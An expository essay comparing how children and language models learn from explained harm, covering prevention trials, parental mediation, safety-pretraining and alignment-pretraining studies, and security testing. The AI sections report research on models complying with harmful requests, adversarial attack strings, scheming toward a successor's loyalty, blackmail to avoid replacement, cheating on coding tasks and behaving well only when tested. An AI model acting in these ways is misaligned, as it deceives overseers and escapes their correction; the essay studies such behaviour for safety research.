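Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed randomised and near-randomised trials of prison visits meant to deter young people from crime for Cochrane. They found nine trials with 946 young people and could combine the data on new offences from seven. The odds of offending were about 1.7 times as high among those who had visited. If 40 of every 100 teenagers would have offended anyway, about 53 would do so after a visit. The trials were small and old, and some did not strictly follow random assignment, but these flaws are unlikely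 to have hidden a real benefit.

The trials do not show why the visits backfired. Some teenagers may have admired the prisoners or taken the shouting as a challenge. The visits also brought together young people who were already in trouble, which other research suggests can be harmful in itself.

In *When Interventions Harm* (1999), Dishion, McCord and Poulin described two experiments on preventing delinquency. In one, researchers randomly assigned high-risk children aged about 11 to 14 to group sessions for teenagers, sessions for parents, both, or neither. Those who met in teenage groups later smoked more, and their teachers reported more delinquency. The other, a much older project in Massachusetts, gave boys years of counselling and practical help. Decades later, these boys had fared worse than similar boys who received no help, and the harm was concentrated among those the project had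 sent to summer camp more than once.

Dishion and colleagues suggested an explanation based on recordings of boys talking with their friends. Some friends laughed when a boy described breaking rules, and boys whose friends rewarded such talk were more likely to get into trouble later. In a group session, laughter from the other members may encourage rule-breaking even when the leader teaches good lessons.

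Peers can undo a lesson, but how often they do is uncertain. Weiss and colleagues (2005) compared many treatments for antisocial youths and found little sign that group treatment was generally worse than individual treatment. A well-run group that includes some better-behaved members may be safe.

### What separates helpful from harmful lessons

Hansen and Graham (1991) compared the parts of a drug course by assigning 12 schools to four versions of it, for pupils of about 12 or 13. All four gave information about drugs. The second added practice in refusing them, the third corrected pupils' beliefs about how many people their age used them, and the fourth did both. Teenagers usually overestimate how common drug use is, and pupils who learned the true figures were less likely to start drinking or using marijuana. Practice in refusing made little difference by itself. Pupils who don't want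 a cigarette already know how to refuse one, and pupils who think everybody smokes may not want to refuse.

Warnings against a behavior can encourage it if they suggest that it is common. Starting in the late 1990s, the US government ran a large advertising campaign against drugs. Hornik and colleagues (2008) followed young people through several rounds of interviews and found no benefit from the campaign. In some rounds, those who had seen more of the advertisements were later less firmly opposed to marijuana. The researchers thought that so many warnings might have implied that drug use was common.

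These findings help explain why DARE failed even though it included accurate facts and refusal practice. Its refusal lessons warned children about pressure from friends, which may have suggested that their friends used drugs. The person giving the lesson also matters, because teenagers take their idea of normal behaviour largely from one another, and a police officer cannot easily supply it. In Scared Straight and the treatment groups, the people the teenagers watched most closely were those who had misbehaved.

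Accurate content matters even when it does not change behaviour on its own. The abstinence programmes left some pupils with false beliefs about condoms, and a teenager who believes that condoms never prevent HIV has one less reason to use them. Comprehensive courses gave pupils a way to reduce their risk if they ignored the advice to wait. Drug education offers fewer such fallbacks, which may be one reason its effects are smaller.

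Apart from Hansen and Graham's trial, the evidence for this explanation comes from comparing programmes that differed in many ways at once. A course with better content may also have had more enthusiastic teachers or older pupils. Hansen and Graham's trial had only 12 schools, so a few unusual ones could have affected the result.

### Parents who restrict and parents who explain

Parents face the same choice when a child wants to watch something violent or sexual. Researchers distinguish restrictive mediation, in which parents set rules about what children may see, from active mediation, in which parents talk with them about what they see. Some parents do neither and just watch with the child.

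Amy Nathanson and Joanne Cantor (2000) tested whether a brief instruction could change how children respond to a violent cartoon. They showed children a cartoon in which Woody Woodpecker repeatedly attacks a man, and asked some of them beforehand to keep the man's feelings in mind. Boys gave more aggressive answers after watching unless they had received this instruction. Girls were largely unaffected either way. Both groups of boys saw the same violence, so the difference came from the instruction. The children were tested immediately after one cartoon, so the study does not show whether such instructions have a lasting effect.

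Most other evidence comes from surveys. Nathanson found in 1999 that children were less inclined to aggression if their parents discussed or limited violent television, and more inclined to it if their parents watched it with them, perhaps because the children took their parents' silence as approval. In a later survey of older students, those whose parents had restricted television thought less of their parents and were more likely to watch the forbidden programmes with friends, as Locke would have predicted. Prosser and Edwards cite research that links overprotective parenting to more online bullying, and shared decisions about internet use to less.

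Surveys cannot show whether the parenting or the child's behavior came first. A parent may impose strict rules because a child is already in trouble. A parent who talks patiently about television also probably talks patiently about everything else, which could explain the child's behavior.

Trials of lessons for parents avoid part of this problem. *Effect of Parent‐Based Sexual Health Education on Parent–Adolescent Communication* (2025) pooled three randomised trials that measured when teenagers first had sex. In all three, teenagers first had sex later when their parents had taken part. Three of five studies also found more consistent condom use. The size of the effect on first sex varied widely between trials, and there were signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

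### Age limits for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media companies to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, but children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government said companies had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts.

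That figure shows that companies acted, but some children had several accounts, and others may have opened new ones under a false age. Children can also still see public posts on some sites without logging in. To find out whether the law helps children, researchers need to measure sleep, distress, bullying and contact with friends over several years. Because the law applied to the whole country at once, there is no Australian control group. Researchers can compare children just under 16 with those just over it, or Australia with similar countries, but neither comparison is as reliable as a randomised trial.

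Experiments with adults suggest that the benefits of leaving social media may be small. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid a randomly chosen group of American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news. Teenagers might gain more because they are more sensitive to what their friends think, or they might gain less if their friends make plans online.

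Restrictions in one place may also have little effect on what young people do elsewhere. Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools, some of which restricted phones while others allowed them. Mental well-being was similar in both kinds of school. Pupils at the schools with restrictions used their phones less during the school day, but not reliably less over the whole week. The study did not randomly assign schools to restrict or allow phones.

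An age limit postpones exposure, as Rousseau advised, but does not provide the guide Locke recommended. The Australian law may protect children while they are under 16, but the trials of sex and drug education suggest that what they have learned by the time they open an account should also matter.

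## Language models trained on explained harm

A developer who finds harmful text in a model's training data can remove it, or keep its subject and add an explanation. A parent whose child wants to watch something violent has much the same choice. In *Safety Pretraining*, Pratyush Maini and colleagues compared the two approaches, using a method modelled on how adults teach children. They write that children start in homes and classrooms where adults control what they see, and learn about violence and injustice later, in lessons that emphasise ethics.

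The researchers pretrained several 1.7-billion-parameter language models on educational web pages, mathematics and computer code. The models differed mainly in how the researchers handled the harmful web pages.

### Scores, rewritten texts and refusals

The researchers first gave the web pages safety scores from 0 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored a sample and gave a short reason for each score. Two programs that needed less computing power then scored pages in bulk, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores. Using the higher score catches more harmful text but also marks more harmless text as harmful. One model they tried gave a 4 to a jokey article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

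The language model Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. It had instructions to give context before any sensitive idea, explain why the idea was sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read by itself. Using twelve prompts, it produced more than 100 billion tokens of text in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures.

One of the original pages was the caption to a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. According to the caption, two of the Black victims were still hanging and the third was on the ground, and postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs in America. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent calls lynching "a very painful part of our history" and connects it to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different.

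The dialogue has the explanation that the caption lacked, but it has fewer facts. The published excerpt leaves out Duluth, the year and the souvenirs, though these may come up later in the conversation. The souvenirs are arguably the most important detail, because they show how readily ordinary people accepted the killings. The dialogue also adds trees, which the caption doesn't mention. Recontextualisation is supposed to keep the facts, but this example suggests that a small model can lose some and invent others when it rewrites a text.

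The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines. The assistant had to acknowledge the request without judging the user, explain what was wrong with it and, where appropriate, suggest an alternative. To add variety, the researchers often replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with names or occupations, such as student and teacher.

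Llama then rewrote these conversations as ethics articles in the style of a blog or an educational website. The researchers call these articles moral education. Both the refusals and the articles explain why something is harmful, but only the refusals show an assistant declining a request.

### Tags that mark harmful text

In the full system, the researchers also tagged unsafe passages with a special token meaning that the content might be unsafe. They inserted it at about one in twenty positions, chosen at random, in each unsafe passage and never in safe text. RogerDearnaley had similarly suggested on LessWrong keeping bad examples but labeling them as bad.

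A model trained this way learns to predict the tag along with the rest of the text. It should give the tag a probability of about 5% in the middle of a harmful passage and close to zero in a harmless one. Developers can therefore use this probability as a built-in warning while the model generates text.

The researchers' decoding method, Safe Beam Search, uses this warning to choose what the model writes. The method keeps several possible continuations at once and extends them one token at a time:

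1. The model proposes several next tokens for each continuation.
2. For each extended continuation, the program checks how likely the model thinks the tag is to come next.
3. The program discards the half with the highest tag probabilities.
4. From the rest, it keeps the continuations that the model considers most probable as ordinary text.

Suppose the program is choosing between four continuations of a harmful request. The two that the model is most likely to produce begin to give instructions, and their tag probabilities are 4% and 3%. The other two begin to decline, with tag probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1%. The program drops the first two, so the model declines even though it would otherwise have been more likely to comply.

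Tomasz Korbak and colleagues used similar tags earlier, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They marked pretraining text according to how well it matched human preferences. Their models could learn from both good and bad text, and could then be prompted with the marks to produce the good kind. The models were small, with about 100 million parameters, but they produced less toxic text than models the researchers corrected by fine-tuning after pretraining.

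Other researchers later added tags only during fine-tuning, which takes less compute. *Safety Pretraining* includes a test of this approach. After some further training on harmless mathematics, models given the tags only in fine-tuning complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% for models given them in pretraining.

### What each part contributed

All the models received much the same post-training, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Immediately afterwards, they all refused nearly everything they should, so the test showed little difference between them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Customers often fine-tune models on harmless data like this, and doing so can weaken earlier safety training. The table gives the attack success rate after this fine-tuning.

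| Training text | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | – |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | −5.1 |
| Full system with tags | About 8% | About −12 |

Moral education lowered the attack success rate by 5.1 points, less than the 8.5 points for refusals, although the researchers credit it with "the largest gain". It did bring the rate to its lowest point before the tags, but most of the fall had already happened. Its effect was also proportionally smaller, since refusals removed about a quarter of the remaining successful attacks and moral education about a fifth.

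The training order may have put moral education at a disadvantage, because the articles came last and covered the same harmful pages as the refusals, which left the model less to learn from them. The articles might have had more effect without the refusals. No model in the series was trained on the articles but not the refusals, so the series cannot show how much either would do by itself.

The largest step came with the tags. But the decoding method contributes to that result by discarding risky continuations as the model writes, so the 8% does not measure how well the model would behave without it. Someone who downloads the model can use an ordinary decoding method instead.

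The second row is the most surprising because the model trained only on the safest pages complied more often than the one trained on raw text. The researchers think a model with no experience of harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This supports MiguelDev's worry about the rabbit, but only as it applies to a model's propensity to comply with harmful requests, which is what the test measures. Developers who filter out dangerous biology mostly want to limit how much a model can help when it does comply.

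Chance could also explain part of the five-point difference, since two training runs on the same data rarely produce identical models. In later work by some of the same researchers, a model trained only on safe text again did worst when tested right after pretraining, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

None of this reduced the models' general ability much. Their average score on nine standard tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%. Mathematics was the weakest point, with a score of 4.7% after the researchers added refusals and moral education, compared with 7.0% for raw text.

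### Understanding or practice at refusing

The researchers conclude that their method improved the model's ability to understand why a request is unsafe. The attack tests cannot establish this, because they record only whether the model complied. The refusal conversations also train the model to give the same response that the tests count as success. A model could learn to refuse any request that resembles the ones in those conversations without learning why they are unsafe.

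Practice at turning people down seems to have been valuable for the model but nearly useless for the pupils in Hansen and Graham's trial. This may be because a model that has mostly learned to continue web pages has more to learn about refusing.

The rewritten pages are better evidence about explanation because the researchers designed them to inform readers, not to demonstrate refusal. The fall from 43.8% to 33.6% shows that adding them helped, but it doesn't separate the effect of explanation from the effect of exposure to the subject. The comparison with raw text comes closer to doing so, since both models were trained on text about sensitive subjects. The model trained on rewritten pages did better by 5.2 points.

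Even this comparison is flawed, because developers had already trained Llama to be polite and cautious, and a model that reads 100 billion tokens of Llama's writing may pick up that manner. To separate the effect of Llama's manner from that of the moral comments, researchers could have Llama rewrite the same pages clearly but without any moral comment. They could also remove the explanations from the refusals and see whether the refusals still worked.

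The researchers tested the safety-pretrained model on 300 harmless requests that touched on controversial or harmful subjects, and it answered them at least as helpfully as the standard model did. This gives some reason to think that it learned discernment and not just a habit of refusing, because a model that had only become more suspicious would find this hard to do. However, the paper's introduction mentions a modest rise in needless refusals, which doesn't fit well with this result.

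Another useful test would be to ask the model which requests are dangerous and why, using examples of harm that its training never covered. McGuire's laboratory got mixed results on whether refuting some arguments protects people against new ones, so a model's refusals may not extend to unfamiliar harms.

### When explained harm should enter training

*Safety Pretraining* applied all its methods from the start of training, although it describes the kind of order that the comparison with childhood implies, with safe material first, then explained harm, then refusals. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) explain this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* All five of them had worked on the earlier paper, so their account is reliable.

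Sam and colleagues then tested the order directly. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they added explained harm and refusals at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. In some versions they also used tags. The table shows which starting point worked best with ordinary sampling, which picks from the ten most probable next tokens, and with the decoding method that uses tags.

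| Test | Ordinary sampling | Decoding with tags |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | The start |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | The start |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | About 20% | The start |
| Against computer-generated attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack strings in the last row are sequences of characters that an algorithm adds to a harmful request and adjusts until the model complies. For tags, an early start was best against plain harmful requests, but a later start was better against an attacker using this algorithm.

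With ordinary sampling, a model did best after a sheltered start followed by explained harm, which is roughly the order that Aristotle and Locke recommended for children. Sam and colleagues suggest that the model first needs to learn language and general knowledge, and that early safety lessons may teach it only shallow rules. The concern about shallow rules resembles Locke's emphasis on understanding, but the experiment doesn't show that the safe text gave the model a good character to protect, which was the philosophers' main reason for sheltering the young.

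Tags probably benefit from an early start because the decoding method depends on how accurately the model predicts the tag, and a model that sees the tag throughout pretraining gets more training in predicting it. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity separated safe from unsafe text best in models that had seen tags from the beginning.

Starting earlier also means more explained text in total. A model that starts at 20% of training has 480 billion tokens left, compared with 240 billion for one that starts at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, so quantity cannot be the whole explanation. Giving every model the same amount of explained text at different times would be a cleaner test of the effect of timing.

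Delay may also have reduced the models' knowledge. On a trivia test, the model trained on explained harm from the start answered 12.7% of questions correctly. Accuracy was 10.0% when this material was introduced 20% of the way through training, and about 6% when it was introduced at 60% or not at all. The earlier study found almost no such loss from training only on safe pages, so the size of this effect remains uncertain.

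### Stories about well-behaved AI

A model's training data also includes text about AI systems, including novels in which they turn on people and research papers that warn they might. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such text affects how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant. The paper calls the worst possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns that AI systems misbehave and then does the same.

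Researchers trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed text about AI and about hostile non-human minds, which was about 9% of the pretraining data. For the other two, they kept the ordinary text and added invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These included news articles, lectures and science fiction about an AI system facing a difficult choice. The system behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

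The documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, and the good examples often showed it considering a harmful action before deciding against it. In that respect they are more like the postcard dialogue than a collection of simple praise for AI.

The test had 4,174 questions with two possible answers each. In one, the model is asked to design its successor, and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts, and wrote their invented documents around the same situations. The other questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before post-training.

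| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing discussion of AI helped, but adding good examples helped far more. Doing both helped little more than adding good examples alone. Bad examples had a much weaker effect, and none on the questions without matching documents.

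The fall from 45% to 9% on the matching questions is partly because the model was trained on an average of 2,815 documents per question in which an AI made the right choice in a similar situation. The textbook questions are a fairer test, and the result on them was just as strong. However, they still cover the same broad subjects in the same format, and a model that picks the right answer about an imaginary AI might not make the same choice while carrying out a long task.

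The benefit persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories gave misaligned answers to 9% of the matching questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on bad stories also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behaviour may make it easier to correct in later training.

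Developers may not need to include the good stories from the start of training. In a separate comparison after post-training, the model trained on them throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time. A model trained on them only in the final 1% of training before post-training did so 15.2% of the time, with about a tenth as many tokens of stories. A company can therefore add stories to an existing model without repeating months of pretraining. The stories lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

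The stories did not prevent emergent misalignment, and Tice and colleagues still consider methods such as inoculation prompting the best defence against it.

#### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a stronger test in March 2026. Its lead author was Tomasz Korbak, who had also worked on tagging. Korbak and colleagues took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice's documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. All three then received reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect of the documents.

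The three models ranked in the expected order on Tice's own questions, but the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In ordinary conversation, the good and bad stories mostly had similar effects. The good stories led to better behaviour in a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the bad stories led to better answers about people's long-term wellbeing.

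Yet models trained on either set of stories did at least as well on every conversation test as those trained on none. Training on stories about the subject may have helped, however the stories ended. OpenAI suggests that such documents could make alignment failures more noticeable to the model, and so easier for later training to correct. This matches the odd result in Tice's post-trained models. It is also roughly what MiguelDev would predict, although the stories give reasons alongside the bad behaviour they describe, so the result is little evidence about raw harmful text.

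The three models were indistinguishable on average in tasks where they acted as agents, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating. Further reinforcement learning mattered more than the stories did. Stories about good behaviour therefore seem to have little influence on how models behave in situations very unlike those in the stories.

The OpenAI experiment used only about 340 million tokens of stories and added them after pretraining, so using more stories or adding them earlier might work better. The researchers also raise the possibility that such stories teach a model to notice when someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only during tests would look like a success in most of these experiments.

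### The proposal to raise a model

In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose rewriting the whole training corpus as the experience of one learner, which goes much further than adding explained text to ordinary data. They object that developers now teach a model almost everything it knows before giving it any values, then add the values as a thin layer that attackers can remove.

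Their model would read *Moby Dick* as a diary entry that begins "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". It would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land. The researchers hope that using a single "I" throughout the text would tie the model's knowledge to its values, making it hard to use one without the other.

The lessons would follow the order of a child's education. Early texts would define honesty in simple terms, later ones would describe historical corruption and its consequences, and the last would present hard dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The model would learn about wrongdoing only from narrators who disapprove of it.

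Aydin and colleagues present no experiment, and later evidence gives their proposal mixed support. The results of *Safety Pretraining* favour putting values into pretraining. But Aydin and colleagues want those values there "from training token 1 onward", whereas Sam's models often did better with a later start, and Tice's stories worked nearly as well when added at the end. Neither Sam's experiment nor Tice's tested a continuous first-person narrator, which is the most original part of the proposal.

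They know that comparing a model to a child is risky, but they defend the comparison by arguing that people are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has ever brought up to share human values. That is a good reason to look to childhood for ideas, but we cannot tell from one successful example which parts of an upbringing matter. A child also has a body and feels affection for the people teaching it, and a model gets neither from a story about a grandfather.

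Existing language models would do the rewriting, because no group of people could rewrite so much text. Aydin and colleagues accept that attackers can manipulate these models, but argue that this doesn't matter while the models work in private, where nobody is trying to mislead them. But a well-meaning model can get facts wrong without being manipulated, as the postcard suggests, and the new model would then learn those mistakes along with the values.

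#### Checking what the model has learned

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) trace the idea of bringing up a machine to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that building a "child machine" and educating it might be easier than programming an adult mind. They object that Aydin's proposal leaves nobody able to check which values the model has absorbed. Turing expected that a teacher might not fully understand what was going on inside the pupil.

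They address this by writing some values down as rules that a program can check, each with a priority. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is, and telling the truth would endanger a life. Protecting life has a priority of 100 and truthfulness has a priority of 50, so the program selects the lie but still records it as a lie. Joffo's father reached much the same conclusion in occupied Paris.

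A program like this has to identify what is happening before it can apply the rules. If it mistakes emotional pressure for ordinary advice, it will approve manipulation even if it applies every rule correctly. Drechsler and Plump acknowledge this limit. Written values make a model's priorities easier to inspect, but some part of the system still has to recognise harm.

### Anthropic and the comparison with parents

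Amanda Askell, a philosopher who leads the work on the personality of Anthropic's commercial model, Claude, has compared that work to raising a child. She is also the main author of a document of more than 20,000 words about the values and character that the company wants Claude to have.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that shaping Claude has "analogies to parents raising a child" but is also quite different. Anthropic has much more influence over Claude than a parent has over a child. It also sells Claude's services, and this commercial incentive might affect the traits it encourages.

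Claude's developers prefer good judgement to strict rules in most cases, and try to explain the rules they do set. One reason is that an explanation should help Claude in situations that no rule anticipated. Another is that training Claude to behave a certain way in one situation can affect how it behaves in others. If they trained Claude to always recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this would not help, Claude might learn that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, and act on that elsewhere.

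The experiments on emergent misalignment make this worry reasonable, and Betley's teaching examples suggest that giving a reason can help. But the user gave the reason in those examples, and the result doesn't show that a long explanation of ethics would have a similar effect.

On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses the document. Some training teaches Claude the document's contents. In other training, Claude produces conversations to which the document might apply and thinks about how to respond in line with it. During reinforcement learning, a model compares possible answers and rewards the one that better fits the document. Because the explanations help to produce examples and rewards, Claude practises the behaviour as well as reading the reasons for it. As with the refusals in *Safety Pretraining*, it is hard to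 tell how much the practice and the reasons each contribute.

Askell has acknowledged this uncertainty. In a Vox interview in January 2026, Sigal Samuel asked her whether the document really shapes Claude's values or only the values Claude pretends to have. Askell wanted "more and better science" on the question, and described judging models as a whole, by looking for more nuance and understanding in their answers. Such impressions are useful to someone who works with a model every day, but they can mislead, as they did with DARE's graduates, who thought well of their course. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on the same rules, give the reasons for the rules to only one copy, and compare the two in situations that neither had met.

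Critics have other objections to the comparison. In *A New Kind of Entity*, Newcomer presented Askell with a darker version of the comparison, in which a parent has so much control that the child mistakes the parent's values for its own. The podcast hosts Bender and Hanna mocked talk of a chatbot's "soul" in an episode on the same Vox interview. The New Yorker's *Does A.I. Need a Constitution?* (2026), by the historian Jill Lepore, raises the political concern that public responsibility is passing from constitutional government to private companies. Parents also choose their children's values without a vote, but each family affects only a few people.

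Askell also argued on *Scaling Laws* that developers should give a capable model plenty of context, just as companies explain the job to the people they hire. This comparison fits better than parenthood in one respect, because a new employee, like a pretrained model, arrives with habits and enough knowledge to follow an explanation, while a newborn has neither. But a manager can usually rely on an employee's upbringing, whereas a developer who explains the rules after pretraining is also responsible for everything the model read before.

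## Security testers

A penetration tester attacks an organisation's computers or buildings with its permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. The tester and the client first agree on what to test. The tester then looks for flaws, tries to use them, and records how far an intruder could have got. Afterwards, the tester writes a report for the client, explaining each flaw and suggesting a repair. The client may pay for a second test after making the repairs.

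Security testing is a protective profession, an occupation whose members must know a harm in detail to prevent or treat it. Unlike most such professions, it also requires its members to be able to carry out the harm. A large organisation may have thousands of known flaws in its software and time to repair only some of them. Many are harmless in practice because another safeguard prevents their use, but several minor flaws together may let an intruder in. The surest way to find out which flaws matter is to try to exploit them. A test also shows whether staff notice a break-in.

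Most people who work in computer security do not need to know how to attack a system. An employee who installs updates or watches for unusual logins has to recognise an attack but seldom has to carry one out. People have long disagreed about who needs to know how to attack systems, and about whether anyone should teach it openly.

### The lock controversy of 1851

In 1851 the American locksmith Alfred Hobbs came to London for the Great Exhibition, a world's fair, to sell locks for a New York firm, and announced that he could open the best English locks. Chubb, a leading English maker, had designed its "detector" lock to jam when someone tried to pick it, which would also warn the owner. Hobbs opened one in front of witnesses in about 25 minutes. He then tried a lock that the Bramah company had displayed in its shop window for decades, with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could open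 it. Hobbs opened it after about 51 hours of work over 16 days and collected the money.

Many people thought Hobbs had helped burglars. He and the writer Charles Tomlinson answered them in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), which Tomlinson edited. It argues that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". Honest owners went on trusting their locks because they did not know a thief could open them.

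This argument is good for flaws that criminals already know, but weaker for the Bramah lock, since apparently nobody had opened it in all the years it stood in the window. Hobbs may therefore have taught burglars something new, though the method took 51 hours and few burglars could have worked on a stranger's door that long. Hobbs also had his own locks to sell, and a few years later another American, Linus Yale, picked the model Hobbs had been promoting.

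Publicity pushed English lock makers to improve their designs. But an owner who read about the Chubb lock in the newspaper still had to buy a new lock, and was less safe until then if local burglars had read about it too. Software makers can send a repair to millions of customers within days, so they have more reason to want flaws found and to ask for a little time before anyone publishes them.

### A university course on writing viruses

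In 2003 the University of Calgary in Canada announced an undergraduate course on computer viruses and other malware (software written to do harm). Other universities already taught the subject, but IT Business reported that Calgary's students would create malware themselves in a controlled laboratory. John Aycock, who designed the course, believed that professionals who want to stop viruses should also be able to write them. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) accused the university of "barking up the very wrong tree".

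Two associations of antivirus professionals also condemned the course. According to eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, they argued that students could instead take apart the many viruses already in circulation, or write safe programs that demonstrate an infection but cannot reproduce. In Times Higher Education, Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos called the course "an appalling idea" and said the world already had 80,000 viruses.

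Doug Dagworthy, who worked for an American computing company, defended the course with much the same argument as Hobbs. He told eWeek that real virus writers already had the tools they needed, and that most people who take formal classes would not use their knowledge for evil. A reader of Virus Bulletin who also disagreed with its criticism expected the outcry to force Aycock to stop, but the university refused to drop the course.

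*Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the safeguards. The course was open only to fourth-year computer science students (eSecurity Planet, *College Hacking Course Kindles Fiery Debate*). Students spent about a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics before they could enter the laboratory. They also had to sign an agreement written by the university's lawyers, and anyone who preferred not to sign could move to another course.

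Students then worked in pairs on computers that ran only when both partners had logged in, so misusing one would take two people. The laboratory had brick walls, a single door with an electronic lock, two cameras and no connection to an outside network. A line of bright tape on the floor marked where everyone had to leave phones and disks. Aycock made sure the students saw him leave his own phone there. When the course ended, technicians wiped the hard drives.

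Aycock and Barker based the first version of their laboratory rules on those for handling dangerous germs. They thought technical barriers could never be enough, because a student could write a virus outside the laboratory. Only the lessons, the legal agreement and the student's own character could prevent that, and Aycock and Barker had not measured how well these worked. Their plan for an escaped virus covered investigation afterwards, but they could not be sure of quickly reaching the right people at antivirus companies.

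However, they reported no security problems in the laboratory, and opinion soon softened. Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005) describes plans to add spam and spyware to the university's teaching. According to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*, the industry responded more warmly this time. The head of SurfControl, a spam-filtering company, said it would rather hire an engineer who had already learned how spam and spyware work.

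The critics' best argument was that students could learn as much by studying existing viruses. Neither side compared graduates who had written viruses with graduates who had only studied them. In *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game, players who practised the harm were not detectably better at recognising it than the other players, but such a short game is a poor guide to the effects of a term of programming.

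### Permission, scope and disclosure

A tester and a thief may break into a computer in exactly the same way. The owner's permission makes the tester's work legitimate, and careful testers get it in writing before they start. The agreement also specifies which systems the tester may attack, on which dates, what the tester must not do, and whom to call if something breaks. Testers who move from a client's website into a supplier's computers are outside the agreement's scope, and the client's permission doesn't protect them there.

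Criminal law supports these agreements. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and Britain's Computer Misuse Act both make it an offence to enter a computer without authorisation, and good intentions are not a complete defence. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith, but the department could change that policy.

Even written permission can be disputed when people disagree about who has the authority to give it. In September 2019 two employees of Coalfire, an American security company, entered a courthouse in Dallas County, Iowa, at night. The state's court administration had hired them to test the building's security, and they carried a letter confirming this. The county sheriff arrested them because he believed the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors charged them with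 burglary and dropped the case several months later.

Coordinated disclosure is a different arrangement, used for flaws in products that many people use. The person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and gives it time to prepare a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Without a deadline, a company might leave its customers exposed indefinitely. The delay keeps the flaw from criminals who have not yet found it, which Hobbs's public demonstration could not do.

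Employers may also check a tester's criminal record, references and qualifications. Unlike doctors, testers don't need a licence in most countries. Some employers accept people with a criminal past. Kevin Mitnick spent about five years in prison for breaking into computer networks and later ran a company that tested clients' networks.

### Incident responders who became attackers

Ransomware is malware that locks an organisation's files until the organisation pays. Victims often hire incident responders to investigate the attack and restore the files. Sometimes they also hire a negotiator to deal with the criminals. In 2025 US prosecutors accused people in these jobs of carrying out ransomware attacks themselves. Ryan Goldberg had managed incident response at the security company Sygnia. Kevin Martin had negotiated for victims at the company DigitalMint, where Angelo Martino also worked.

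All three men have pleaded guilty. Goldberg and Martin did so in December 2025 and each received a four-year sentence in spring 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. Martino received a 70-month sentence in July, according to the department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*.

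Security Affairs' *Two US cybersecurity experts sentenced in ransomware case, third awaits July ruling* describes how the men attacked five American companies in 2023. They demanded $300,000 from a drone manufacturer, $5 million from a doctor's office and about $10 million from a medical device company. Only the device company paid a ransom, of about $1.2 million. The men also caused patients' data to leak from the doctor's office. DigitalMint denied any wrongdoing, dismissed its two employees and cooperated with the investigation.

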